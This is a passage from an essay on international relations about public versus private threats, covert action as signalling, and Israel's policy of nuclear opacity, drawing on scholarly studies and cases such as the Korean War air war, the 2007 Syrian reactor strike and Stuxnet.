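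Jimmy Carter suffered politically after threatening Iran over the American hostages in Tehran, but Snyder and Borghard conclude that voters punished him for a weak policy, which they would have disliked even if he had made no threat. The public had become more hawkish than Carter before he threatened military action in April 1980. In January, 58 percent of Americans thought he should have taken stronger action.

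They also found that leaders usually avoid threats they cannot back out of. A warning of "grave consequences", for example, commits a president to very little. Baum (2004), in *Going Private*, studied American behaviour in international crises from 1946 to 1994 and similarly found that when American interests were modest, presidents were less likely to speak publicly about an adversary, unless they were quite confident of winning a war.

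The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises from 1875 to 1962, each of which involved at least one democracy and ended without war. He argued that the theory of audience costs works only if the adversary understands that a democratic leader would find it hard to back down, and he found little sign that adversaries reasoned this way. In his essay in *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2014), he argued that Kennedy did not feel bound to do whatever it took to save South Vietnam, despite his public statements.

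Slantchev replies that Trachtenberg's criticisms are hard to reconcile, because leaders have no reason to avoid public threats that do not bind them, and adversaries ought to notice when threats do bind leaders. Slantchev also finds cases in Trachtenberg's own evidence that support the theory. In 1911, for example, the German foreign minister stirred up public feeling over Morocco, and his government suffered heavy political damage when it accepted a settlement that Germans saw as a humiliation.

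Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, doubt that archives can settle the question. A leader who planned to use public anger as a bargaining tool would have good reason not to write the plan down, since voters might not cooperate if they found out. So the lack of a written plan is weak evidence that nobody had one.

Audience costs may also be impossible to observe when they work best. If the penalty for backing down is very high, leaders will not make threats they might abandon, so researchers will never see the penalty imposed. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, note that some scholars call these costs the "dark matter" of political science. Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders choose their threats carefully, but answer that some still get caught making empty ones, and that researchers can then observe the consequences.

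Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco tried to avoid the problem by estimating each country's audience costs from its pattern of disputes. They found that higher audience costs encourage a country to start disputes, because it can commit to standing firm. But they also make other countries less willing to challenge it, and this second effect is large enough that higher costs would lead to more peace overall. The estimates rely on a model in which leaders respond to audience costs, so they are not independent evidence that leaders do.

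The experiments are good evidence that some voters dislike empty threats, but the historical cases cast doubt on whether this dislike often decides a crisis. A leader who makes a threat privately may therefore give up less credibility than Fearon's theory implies.

### How a private threat can work

A public threat can also make it harder for the target to give in, because its own citizens are watching. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) adds this to the bargaining model by giving both leaders a domestic audience. In this model, a private threat is less credible than a public one, since a bluffer can abandon it with little political damage. But it can be just as effective, because the target's leader can yield without being humiliated.

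In the earlier example, a state had to give up a province it valued at 45 or risk a loss of 90, so it would yield only if it thought punishment was more than 50 percent likely. Suppose that yielding to a public threat would also humiliate its leader, adding 27 to the loss. The total loss from yielding is then 72, and the leader will resist unless punishment seems more than 80 percent likely. A public threat that seems 75 percent likely to be carried out would therefore fail, even though a private one that seems 60 percent likely would succeed.

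Kurizaki's historical example is the US-Canadian dispute over the border of southern Alaska. In 1903 Britain, which still handled Canada's foreign affairs, agreed to send it to a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and one British judge. President Theodore Roosevelt let British ministers know privately that if the tribunal failed to agree, he would ask Congress for authority to draw the line himself. The British judge sided with the Americans on the main question, and the British government could present the result as a legal decision. The American legal case was also strong, so the outcome does not prove that the threat changed the judge's vote.

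A private threat can also put a government's reputation at risk. In *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager cites Anne Sartori's argument that states want to keep a reputation for honest bargaining. An adversary that catches a state bluffing will be slower to believe its next threat, even if no one else heard the first. The state therefore has reason to save its threats for disputes it cares about. This incentive is strongest between governments that expect to bargain again, and it does little to restrain one that thinks the present dispute will decide everything.

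In *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (2013), Yarhi-Milo argues that secret reassurances can be credible because the leader who gives them would suffer at home if they came out. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, took this risk at the end of the Cuban missile crisis when he privately promised the Soviet ambassador that the American missiles in Turkey would be removed. When the ambassador brought him a letter from Khrushchev that put the arrangement in writing, Kennedy handed it back, explaining that its publication could ruin his career. Moscow could thus have hurt the Kennedys by revealing the promise if they broke it, although doing so would also have ended a useful private channel.

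That argument is about assurances and applies less easily to threats. Leaders have something to hide from voters when they privately promise an enemy a concession, but they might be glad if a private threat became public.

### What the White House believed during the Berlin crisis

In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) compared public and private statements using more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63. The documents recorded the Soviets' public and private statements and the White House's judgements of Soviet resolve. Katagiri and Min used statistical learning, in which software learns to classify texts, to measure how these judgements changed in response to Soviet statements and actions.

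Soviet actions affected the White House more than private statements did, and private statements affected it more than public ones. The second finding is the opposite of what a simple version of audience-cost theory would predict. Katagiri and Min attribute it to the noise in public statements. A government that hears speeches, broadcasts and newspaper articles from Moscow every day has trouble telling which of them is a real warning. A message delivered privately to a particular official is easier to recognise as one.

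*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* reports an experiment with 1,203 Americans that had a different result. Public and private threats both made participants think a country was more likely to stand firm, but public threats had a slightly larger effect. The two findings are compatible if noise explains the difference, because survey participants read one clear threat and do not have to pick it out from many other messages.

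The Berlin study is better evidence about how governments judge threats, because the people judging them were officials managing a crisis. But it covers only one crisis and one government. The Soviet leader also made many public threats and withdrew two public ultimatums, so the White House may have had unusually good reason to discount what he said in public.

### Audience costs cannot prove that a weapon exists

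All of this research is about resolve. Fearon's model assumes that each side took the known military balance into account when it decided to enter the crisis, so observable differences in strength have no direct effect on who backs down. The model does not cover the case where one side claims a weapon that the other has never seen.

Audience costs can make a low-resolve leader willing to fight, as in the last row of the table, but these political penalties don't affect whether a missile works.

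A public claim might still be some indirect evidence that a weapon exists. If a leader threatens to use a weapon that does not exist and the rival refuses to give in, the leader will have to back down in front of the voters. If the prize is worth 10 and the audience cost, the leader's loss from backing down publicly, is 30, bluffing is worthwhile only if the rival is more than 75 percent likely to give in. This risk discourages some bluffs, so a leader who makes the claim is somewhat more likely to have the weapon.

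But voters can punish a false claim only if they discover it, and governments seldom let the public inspect secret weapons. A leader who fails to use one can say that it was too dangerous or that the moment had passed. Leaders can also be mistaken about their own weapons, so even a sincere public threat doesn't prove what the weapon can do. Khrushchev made his missile claims publicly, but the Americans used satellite photographs to determine whether they were true.

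A private threat, like a public one, does not prove that the state has the capability behind it. By Sartori's argument, a state has some reason not to lie about its weapons to an adversary it will meet again, but a state that badly needs to look strong today may lie anyway and accept the damage to its reputation. The target of either kind of threat therefore needs evidence of the capability itself.

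### Showing a capability to one adversary

In private revelation, a state gives evidence of its capability to a single adversary through a closed channel. Other countries learn less about the technology than they would from a public demonstration, so fewer of them can copy it. The target can also give its citizens some other reason for conceding, rather than admit that a new weapon frightened it.

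A threat can be made in private, but the adversary who sees the capability can respond just as well as after a public demonstration. Secrecy therefore helps more when the main danger is imitation by third parties than when it is a countermeasure by the target. Secrecy also limits deterrence, because a weapon shown to only one rival does nothing to deter the others.

A target that is shown a capability in private may also suspect a trick. When a state tests a missile in the open, many governments can track the flight and compare their findings, but a target briefed in private has to judge the evidence alone. Even if its leader is convinced, he may have to persuade his generals or cabinet to accept a concession without being free to show them the evidence.

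The target of a private threat may also leak it to win sympathy, or share the technical details with an ally in exchange for help. *Untying Hands After Public Threats*, a conference paper on crisis bargaining, points out that complete secrecy is rare and that threats vary in how open they are. According to Tufts University's report of an event on diplomacy, relying too much on secrecy in negotiations can invite strategic leaks, some of them false. If the target leaks what it learned in private, others are as likely to copy the capability as if it had been revealed publicly, and the target can no longer yield quietly.

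A countermeasure may be worse if the target keeps it secret, because the owner may keep relying on a capability that no longer works. The owner could then press its demands too far, or start a war it expects to win.

There are few documented cases of one side privately revealing a capability to the other. At Munfordville, the Confederates let the Union commander count their guns, and he surrendered. This clearly worked, but it was a battlefield negotiation and involved no secret weapon.

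The best-documented case involving a secret weapon occurred at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, where the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed the end of the Second World War. On 24 July, eight days after the first atomic test, President Truman walked over to Stalin and mentioned that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. According to Truman's memoirs, Stalin showed no special interest and said he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan.

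Stalin already knew about the project from his spies. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who was at Potsdam, later recalled Stalin telling his foreign minister that evening that their own scientists would have to speed up. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. In this case, private disclosure to a rival was followed by an effort to copy the weapon and brought no concession.

Truman's private remark to Stalin is a poor test of coercion, however. The Soviet Union was still an ally, and Truman made no demand, offered no proof, and did not say that the weapon was atomic. Stalin also got a much better demonstration two weeks later at Hiroshima, after which he gave the Soviet bomb project top priority.

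South Africa planned to reveal its nuclear weapons privately but never carried out the plan. In 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had built six nuclear weapons and later dismantled them. He said that if its security had seriously deteriorated, the government would have confidentially told one or more major powers, such as the United States, about the weapons to persuade them to intervene. These potential protectors would have had more reason than an enemy to keep the secret.

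Some private threats may have succeeded without the public ever learning of them. A government that gave way after a secret demonstration would not want to publicize it, and the government that made the threat would want to keep the capability hidden from others. Private revelation may therefore leave the least evidence when it works, which makes it hard to study for much the same reason as audience costs.

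## Can covert action send a message that its target understands?

A government can also demonstrate a capability to an adversary by using it, without admitting responsibility. An operation that nobody traces to its source cannot coerce anyone, because the target does not know whom to fear. But many covert operations are open secrets, in which the target recognises the act and knows who did it, while both governments avoid acknowledging it in public.

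Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, call this implausible deniability. They point out that American definitions of covert action do not distinguish whether others can see who sponsored an operation from whether the sponsor admits it. British officials made this distinction in 1964, during Britain's secret wars in Yemen and Indonesia. They called an operation "untraceable" if others would at best not suspect Britain and at worst could not prove its involvement, and "deniable" if ministers could still deny it in Parliament despite some evidence. President Nasser of Egypt, whose forces Britain was targeting in Yemen, knew enough about the operation to send the people running it a Christmas card.

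### Why would the target believe it?

Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017), in *Covert Communication*, argue that covert action can show resolve if the message is credible and intelligible (the target grasps the basic point). Governments can understand each other's covert acts because their intelligence services watch for the same things and interpret them in similar ways. When a state sends more weapons to a rebel group, the rebels and the rival fighting them notice, even if journalists don't. According to Cormac and Aldrich, each superpower in Angola in the 1970s judged the other's commitment by changes in the amount of aid it sent.

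Carson and Yarhi-Milo give three reasons to believe a message sent through covert action. The state has spent money and sent weapons it cannot recover, it has risked a stronger response from its rival, and its leader has risked trouble at home if the operation comes out. Using declassified records on Soviet and American covert aid in Angola and Afghanistan, they found that both local allies and adversaries drew conclusions about the sender's resolve from that aid.

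O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, finds the case studies persuasive but asks why covert action wouldn't signal weakness. It usually costs less and carries less risk than open intervention, so a state that chooses it may be showing that it is unwilling to do more.

An example shows when she is right. Suppose open intervention is certain to succeed and costs 10, while covert aid succeeds half the time and costs 2. A state that values success at *v* expects *v* − 10 from intervening openly and *v*/2 − 2 from covert aid. It does nothing if *v* is below 4, sends covert aid if *v* is between 4 and 16, and intervenes openly if *v* is above 16. The rival can therefore infer from covert aid that the state cares about success, but not very much. If fear of nuclear war rules out open intervention, even a state that values success at 50 will act covertly, so the rival can no longer infer an upper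 limit on *v*.

Carson and Yarhi-Milo similarly argue that observers discount the open option when a leader is unable to use it. O'Rourke replies that leaders often could use it. She counts 66 covert American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War and 6 open ones. In most of the covert cases, such as Guatemala in 1954, American leaders could have invaded but thought the stakes too low.

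She also asks how a target knows that a covert operation is meant as a signal, since states have many other reasons for secrecy. Covert operations are sometimes meant as signals. Carson told a University of Chicago (2020) podcast that he had found American officials proposing covert harassment of North Vietnam so that the North Vietnamese would detect it and fear that more would follow.

### Soviet pilots in the Korean War

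The largest open secret of the early Cold War was the air war between the superpowers over Korea. In November 1950, as American-led forces approached the Chinese border, Soviet fighter units in China received orders to protect the bridges over the Yalu River, nearby airfields and a hydroelectric station. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Report from the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps of the Soviet Air Forces* (1953), their task later grew to cover North Korean territory to a depth of 75 kilometres. The corps had at most about 60 crews ready for combat until June 1951, and 120 to 150 after that. It claimed to have shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft during the war and admitted losing 319 of its own, along with 110 pilots.

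The Soviets tried to hide all this. In American RadioWorks' *Avoiding World War III*, the historian Kathryn Weathersby says that the pilots wore Chinese uniforms, flew planes with Chinese markings, and had orders not to fly over UN-held territory, where a crash would have exposed them. They were also supposed to speak Korean on the radio, which few of them knew. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley*, they carried small tablets with common messages spelled out in Cyrillic. But in the heat of combat they spoke Russian, and American pilots heard them.

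American intelligence had suspected as much for some time. On 29 March 1951 the US Air Force's interception service reported a "positive indication" of this, based on urgent radio conversations in excellent Russian between pilots and ground controllers. Commenting on this evidence, *Russian pilots identified in Korean War* (1951) judged that the Soviet Union could intervene in the air on a large scale but would probably do no more than protect Chinese and North Korean supply lines. American analysts had thus inferred both the strength of the Soviet force and the limit on its use without any statement from Moscow.

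A later American intelligence estimate, published by the U.S. State Department, described the fighting as a "de facto air war" between the United Nations and the Soviet Union. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) reports that the CIA believed as many as 30,000 Russians were involved. Yet Washington told the public nothing. Paul Nitze, then head of policy planning at the State Department, later explained that Americans would have demanded retaliation, "and we did not want war with the Soviets" (quoted in an article reposted by the Korean War Educator).

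Carson's *Secret Wars* builds a general theory from cases like this one. He argues that a limited war can get out of control if angry publics demand retaliation or if adversaries misread each other's aims. Silence helps prevent both. Voters cannot demand revenge for an attack they have not heard about, and a government that keeps its enemy's secret shows that it too wants to limit the war. Carson compares this to a theatre in which rival governments can see each other backstage, while the public sees only the performance. He calls this cooperation collusion, although it is usually tacit.

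The bargain had limits. Carson told the Chicago podcast that Washington cared a great deal about where the Soviet pilots flew. Washington could tolerate flights that kept North Korea from losing, but he thinks it might have exposed the pilots if they had attacked American troops behind the front.

Korea is good evidence that governments can understand a covert act and respond with restraint, but weaker evidence that they use such acts to send threats. Stalin disguised the Soviet pilots, which suggests that he wanted to avoid detection, or at least to leave the Americans no proof. The pilots were also useful in combat whether or not anybody inferred a threat from their presence. The Americans did not bomb the pilots' bases in China, but they were already determined to keep the war out of China, which had a defence treaty with the Soviet Union. It is therefore hard to tell how much the pilots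 themselves influenced that choice.

The disguise concealed the pilots' nationality, but American airmen still learned what the Soviet-built MiG-15 jet could do every time they fought one.

In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard 2020), the political scientist John Schuessler reports that Carson's theory correctly explains 12 of the 16 interventions in his main case studies, which run from the Spanish Civil War to Afghanistan. Schuessler suspects that in all of these cases the great powers could also tolerate losing, and he doubts that the United States and China would show the same restraint in a war over Taiwan. Collusion can also encourage intervention by making it safer. In an interview, E-International Relations' *Austin Carson* (2019), Carson accepts that a state may be more willing to intervene if it expects its rival to keep quiet.

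### Israel's strike on the Syrian reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria that Israel and the United States had identified as a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Israel had announced its 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor almost at once. This time it refused to confirm anything, and its military censor restricted what Israeli newspapers could print. Syria complained that Israeli planes had entered its airspace but denied that it had a reactor.

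The Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, knew who had bombed the site. Israel's silence spared him a public humiliation that might have forced him to retaliate. He also had his own reason to keep quiet, since a secret reactor would have violated Syria's obligations to international inspectors. The United States waited until April 2008 to publish its intelligence. President George W. Bush said earlier disclosure might have increased the risk of confrontation or Syrian retaliation. Syria did not retaliate, so the case fits Carson's idea that silence can contain a conflict, although Syria was also much weaker than Israel.

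Israel may also have meant its strike on the hidden reactor as a message to Iran. According to Cormac and Aldrich, who draw on Carson and Yarhi-Milo, the strike was meant to show resolve, and it could deter Iran only because nobody believed Israel's denials. Iranian leaders could see that Israel was able to find such a reactor and willing to destroy it.

But that message was probably a by-product. Bombing the reactor was brute force, and Israel had reason to do it whether or not Iran drew any conclusion from it. Iran kept enriching uranium after the strike. The strike also revealed little about what Israel could do to Iran, because an exposed building in a neighbouring country is a far easier target than an underground plant more than 1,000 kilometres away.

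Israel officially acknowledged the strike in March 2018 and released video of it. Israeli leaders then described it as a warning to Iran. Syria had by then been in a civil war for seven years, so Israel had less reason to avoid humiliating Assad. Iran learned almost nothing new about the raid itself from the acknowledgement, which supports the view that it had known all along who was responsible.

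### When the message is lost

Syria could hardly mistake who carried out an air strike, but other covert acts are harder to interpret. In the mid-1960s Britain sent its special forces, the SAS, to raid Indonesian territory, partly to deter Indonesia from attacking Malaysia. Cormac and Aldrich say the raids did not have the intended effect because communication within the Indonesian army was poor. A raid cannot influence a president if news of it never reaches the capital, even if the local commander knows exactly who attacked him.

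The target may also blame someone else. If it thinks that any of three rivals could have carried out an attack, it has less reason to give way to the one that did, and it may retaliate against an innocent state. Joseph and Malis (2026) argue in *Cover Stories* that overt action can make covert action harder to attribute.

Even when the target correctly guesses who attacked it, a government that denies the attack also cannot easily tell the target what it must do to end the attack, or assure it that complying will work. The government can send its terms privately, but the message is an admission that may leak.

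Governments sometimes prefer to keep the target uncertain. In 1980 the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, refused to deny that Britain's intelligence service was sending arms to the Afghan resistance. Officials thought a denial would remove one of the Soviet Union's incentives to seek a political solution. Cormac and Aldrich note that Britain was hinting at more than it was doing. Similarly, they note that Russia's unacknowledged operations have led Western commentators to see Russian involvement in almost everything and to overestimate the country's power.

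An open secret can therefore support a bluff, but it can also frighten the target more than the sponsor intended. Cormac and Aldrich warn that rumours about covert plots may bring a short-term advantage but raise tension and the risk of conflict over time, because the sponsor cannot control what people believe about it.

### Weapons revealed by their use

Stuxnet was a covert operation that depended on a clandestine capability. The virus attacked the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. It changed their speed to damage them while showing the operators normal readings.

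The virus spread beyond the plant, and a security company in Belarus found it in June 2010. Researchers in several countries then analyzed it and published their findings. Press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged involvement.

The discovery of Stuxnet gave Iran excellent evidence of its enemies' ability. They had reached machines that were not connected to the internet and had understood the plant's equipment well enough to break it. Few states could have done that, so Iran's enemies did not need to announce their ability. But the discovery also made the weapon much less useful. Stuxnet relied on four previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Windows, which Microsoft could now repair, and on operators who trusted their screens. Other countries could also study the code.

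After Stuxnet was exposed, Iran still knew that its enemies had once been skilled enough to sabotage its centrifuges and might do it again by another route. That may have worried Iranian leaders, but they continued to install centrifuges and accepted strict limits on them only in 2015, after years of sanctions and negotiations. There is also no good reason to think that the attackers wanted to be found out. They intended sabotage and demonstrated their capability by accident.

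A government can also use a weapon first and hint at it afterwards. In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Washington acknowledged the raid, and President Trump later said that it had involved a secret weapon that disabled Venezuelan equipment, which he called "The Discombobulator". Fortune's *The Discombobulator. I'm not allowed to talk about it* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that he also renewed a threat of military strikes on land. Sullivan's *Trump says U.S. used 'discombobulator' weapon in Maduro raid* (2026), published by Bloomberg, also reports his claim about the weapon.

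Trump disclosed an effect and kept the mechanism secret, as the United States once did with stealth aircraft. But there may have been no single weapon. The Standard's *Trump claims discombobulator used in Maduro capture* quotes a senior American official who said the president was probably conflating several capabilities, including cyber tools that disabled early warning systems and acoustic devices that disorient people.

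Other governments could learn more from the raid itself than from the name Trump gave the capability. If Venezuela's radars and radios failed during the raid, its suppliers and allies had reason to find out why. They could not tell from his remarks whether the same methods would work against better defences, or whether the United States had anything they did not already know about.

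## How has Israel deterred without declaring nuclear weapons?

Israel took more than ten years to admit that it bombed the Syrian reactor in 2007, and it has kept quiet about its own nuclear weapons for much longer. Other governments believe it has an arsenal, but Israel neither confirms nor denies this, a policy Israelis call *amimut*, or opacity. The other eight nuclear-armed states have all acknowledged their weapons, as the historian Avner Cohen points out in *Israel's Nuclear Opacity/Exemption*, his 2019 written statement to the British House of Lords.

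At first, Israel hid its nuclear program. In 1960, American diplomats flying over the Negev desert in an Israeli helicopter noticed the Dimona nuclear facility under construction, and their escort told them it was a textile factory. *60 years of denial about Israel's nuclear weapons program* (2026), a CNN report reprinted by Egypt Independent, cites an Israeli documentary that says officials later walled off the elevator to Dimona's underground plutonium plant before American inspectors arrived.

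Israel secretly assembled its first nuclear devices just before the Six-Day War of June 1967, as a last resort. Because it told nobody about them, they added nothing to whatever deterrent effect Egypt's suspicions about the programme already had.

### The pledge and the 1969 understanding

Since the mid-1960s Israel has said that it will not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East, but it has never officially defined the word. In November 1968, during talks on buying American Phantom jets, the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, told the Pentagon official Paul Warnke that in his personal view a country introduced nuclear weapons by testing them or publicly acknowledging them. By that definition, Israel could own nuclear weapons without having introduced them. Warnke thought that having all the parts of a weapon was enough. According to Burr and Cohen (2014), in *DOD's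 Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969*, the two governments completed the sale and each kept its own interpretation.

Many senior officials in the new Nixon administration wanted to press Israel to stop its nuclear weapons programme, but Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, doubted that the United States could control it. In *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (1969), he suggested that the one achievable aim might be to persuade Israel to keep its weapons secret, because the international consequences would begin only when the public knew about them. One consequence he feared, according to Ynetnews' *Kissinger in 1969*, was that the Soviet Union would give the Arab states a nuclear guarantee. He also saw the drawback of relying on a promise of secrecy, since Israel could let the world know "indirectly but unmistakably" what it had without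 breaking its word.

Nixon met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, on 26 September 1969. There is no known written record of what they agreed, but later documents suggest that Meir promised what the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) calls "no test, no declaration, no visibility". The United States then stopped pressing Israel to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have barred it from having nuclear weapons, and ended its annual visits to Dimona. In 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced that it did.

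### Who does the revealing?

Inside Israel, law and custom discourage people from talking about the arsenal. Military censors review what newspapers print about it, and journalists usually attribute any mention of the weapons to foreign reports. Israel has never published an official nuclear history or authorised an insider to tell the story, according to the National Security Archive. Cohen (2009) writes in *Nuclear Legislation for Israel* that this policy of silence has more public support than any other Israeli security policy.

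But information about Israel's arsenal gets out anyway. Soon after the 1969 understanding, somebody told the *New York Times* that Israel had working weapons. In 1979 an American satellite detected a flash over the South Atlantic. Cohen thinks it was an Israeli test, though the US government said it could not tell. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Israel's bomb*, Prime Minister Ehud Olmert in effect confirmed the arsenal in 2006 by departing from the usual wording. His successor, Benjamin Netanyahu, joked about the "textile factory" in a speech in July 2026.

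The most detailed leak came from Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona. He gave the *Sunday Times* of London photographs and a description of the underground plant, which the paper published in October 1986. Experts who examined his evidence for the paper thought Israel might have enough plutonium for 100 to 200 weapons, far more than most outsiders had assumed. By then Israeli agents had lured Vanunu to Rome and kidnapped him, and an Israeli court later sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The punishment may have discouraged other leakers, but it also made his story more believable, because Israel would have had little reason to kidnap him over a false story.

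Outside researchers now publish regular estimates of Israel's arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists put it at 90 warheads in November 2026, the same as in 2021, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction*. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) also gives 90 and lists them all as stored rather than deployed. The two figures are not independent, because Hans Kristensen worked on both (for the second, see Kristensen and Korda, 2026, in *World nuclear forces*). Other experts' estimates have ranged from fewer than 100 to 300.

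Israel does not acknowledge its nuclear weapons, but its enemies believe it has them, and even a modest suspicion of nuclear weapons can deter. This opacity is a form of selective revelation in which other people do most of the revealing. A nuclear bomb does not depend on secrecy to work, so Israel stays silent mainly to avoid the political consequences of acknowledging its weapons. Its silence also leaves its enemies unsure when it would use them.

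### Did the arsenal limit the war of 1973?

Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces on 6 October 1973, although Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had spoken publicly about Israel's nuclear weapons. Within a day or so they had taken the east bank of the Suez Canal and more than half of the Golan Heights, both of which Israel had captured in 1967. The arsenal did not prevent the war, but historians disagree about whether it limited what the attackers tried to do.

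Egypt and Syria had limited aims in the 1973 war. Egypt planned to take the Suez Canal and a strip of the Sinai desert, going no further than the mountain passes 30 to 40 kilometres from the canal. Syrian troops had orders to stop at the Jordan River unless the high command told them to go on. *The Israeli "Nuclear Alert" of 1973* (Colby, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) presents two interpretations of these plans. Shlomo Aronson argues that Arab leaders may have feared a nuclear response if they crossed Israel's pre-1967 borders, so they chose to fight on occupied land. Yair Evron replies that Sadat never expected to get past the passes, so he had no larger plan that nuclear weapons could have deterred.

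Sadat reportedly told the Israeli minister Ezer Weizman in 1977 that he had not meant to go deeper into the Sinai because "he knew what Israel had". This supports Aronson, but the report is second-hand. Sadat was also seeking peace by then and had reason to play down his wartime ambitions. During the war, Sadat also feared Israel's conventional forces and American intervention. Colby and colleagues think it reasonable that Israel's nuclear weapons played some part in limiting his aims, but doubt that he gave them much attention, since he was not threatening Israel's existence. Egypt's security archives remain closed.

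It is disputed whether Israel used its nuclear weapons to send a signal when the 1973 war was going badly. In 1976 *Time* reported that Israel had hastily assembled 13 atomic bombs. The journalist Seymour Hersh claimed in 1991 that Israel had armed its nuclear forces to blackmail Washington into sending weapons, and to warn Egypt and Syria, through the Soviets, not to cross the pre-1967 borders.

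Colby and colleagues searched American archives and interviewed officials, and found little to support the blackmail story. They conclude that Israel probably readied some of its nuclear forces or missiles, but as a precaution. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, probably suggested preparing for a possible demonstration explosion, and Meir and the other ministers refused. An Israeli study, INSS's *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair*, goes further and denies that Israel manipulated its nuclear arsenal at all.

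William Quandt, who worked on the Middle East at the White House during the war, remembered hearing that Israel's Jericho missiles were on alert. He doubted that any Israeli had made an explicit threat, but wrote that "we knew that a desperate Israel might activate its nuclear option". His account is good evidence that a government can take another state's undeclared weapon into account, but weaker evidence that the weapon changed a decision. Quandt says Nixon ordered the full airlift of arms on 13 October mainly because the Soviets had begun flying supplies to the Arabs and a ceasefire effort had failed.

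Israel may have sent one deliberate signal later in the war. Around 17 October Egypt deployed Scud missiles, which Israel feared might carry nuclear warheads. According to the Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman, the army's chief of staff responded by leaving a missile battery uncamouflaged so that Soviet satellites would spot it and Moscow would assume the missiles could carry nuclear weapons. If he is right, Israel's policy of opacity still allowed it to warn Moscow without telling the public anything.

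### Iraq's missiles in 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel. Iraq had chemical warheads but used only conventional ones. One explanation is that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, feared Israeli nuclear retaliation.

Saddam also had American threats to consider. Just before the war, President George H. W. Bush had warned him in a letter of the strongest possible response if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. There were also practical reasons for restraint. Iraq's chemical warheads were crude and might not have worked well. Conventional missiles might have been enough to provoke Israel into joining the war, which Saddam wanted because it could have split the Arab states from the American-led coalition. He may also have been saving his chemical weapons in case the coalition marched on Baghdad.

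In both wars, the evidence for deterrence is something the attacker did not do. Suppose a historian initially sees a 50 percent chance that Israel's arsenal restrained Sadat. Suppose also that a limited war was certain if it did and 80 percent likely if it did not, because Sadat had other reasons for caution. Learning that the war was limited should then raise the historian's estimate only to 56 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.9).

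Counting more cases does not show that deterrence works, because some of the apparent successes may be cases where nobody had seriously considered attacking. *McNair Paper 45, Notes*, citing Fearon's doctoral thesis, makes this objection to a study by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett. Israel's record is especially hard to interpret because its conventional forces are so superior that few of its enemies since 1967 would have had a realistic chance of destroying it, even if it had no nuclear weapons.

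### Should Israel end opacity?

Defenders of opacity usually argue that it lowers the pressure on Israel's neighbours to build their own nuclear weapons. Arab governments can tolerate an arsenal that Israel does not acknowledge, but an announcement might lead their citizens to demand a response. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig makes this argument in Egypt Independent, warning of a "runaway nuclear arms race". Iraq, Syria and Iran pursued nuclear programmes despite Israel's silence, so opacity has not removed the incentive. Opacity may have mattered more for Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which have close ties to Washington and more to lose.

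Opacity also makes it easier for the United States to support Israel while opposing the spread of nuclear weapons elsewhere. If Israel acknowledged its arsenal, the United States might face calls to impose on Israel the sanctions or arms embargoes it uses against other countries that seek nuclear weapons.

Cohen thinks these benefits are overstated and the costs understated, though his objections concern accountability more than any failure to deter. In his 2019 statement, he argues that the policy made sense in 1969 but now looks like a double standard, keeps Israel out of arms control talks, and prevents Israelis from debating their own weapons. He wants Israel to acknowledge the arsenal, explain its nuclear thinking, and promise to handle the weapons responsibly.

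Louis René Beres, an American scholar of international law, argues that opacity weakens deterrence. He says in *Israel and the Nuclear Threat* (2026) that ending it could make Israel's nuclear deterrent more credible, and he recommends ending it in stages in *How Israel's Shift from 'Deliberate Ambiguity' to 'Selective Disclosure'* (2026). But Israel's enemies already believe that it has nuclear weapons, so merely acknowledging the weapons would tell them little. Stating when Israel would use the weapons would tell them more, but it would also show them how far they could go without provoking a nuclear response. Israel would then lose credibility if an enemy went further and it didn't respond as it had said it would.

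Two recent wars with Iran have made the question more urgent. Israel fought Iran for 12 days in June 2025, and in February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked it together. Iran responded with missiles both times. *Iran's strike near Dimona raises old questions about Israel's nuclear secrets* (QOSHE, 2026) reports that in March 2026 some landed 14 kilometres from the Dimona reactor, injuring at least 20 people but leaving the facility untouched.

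JURIST's *Iran, Israel, and the Risks of Nuclear War* (2026) suggests that nuclear weapons could help Israel deter enemies that have none. Israel's nuclear weapons did not stop Iran from firing conventional missiles, but Iran was already under attack, so Israel could not offer it safety in return for restraint. Openly acknowledging the weapons might not have helped. Russia has never hidden its nuclear weapons, and Ukrainian troops still crossed into its Kursk region in 2024.

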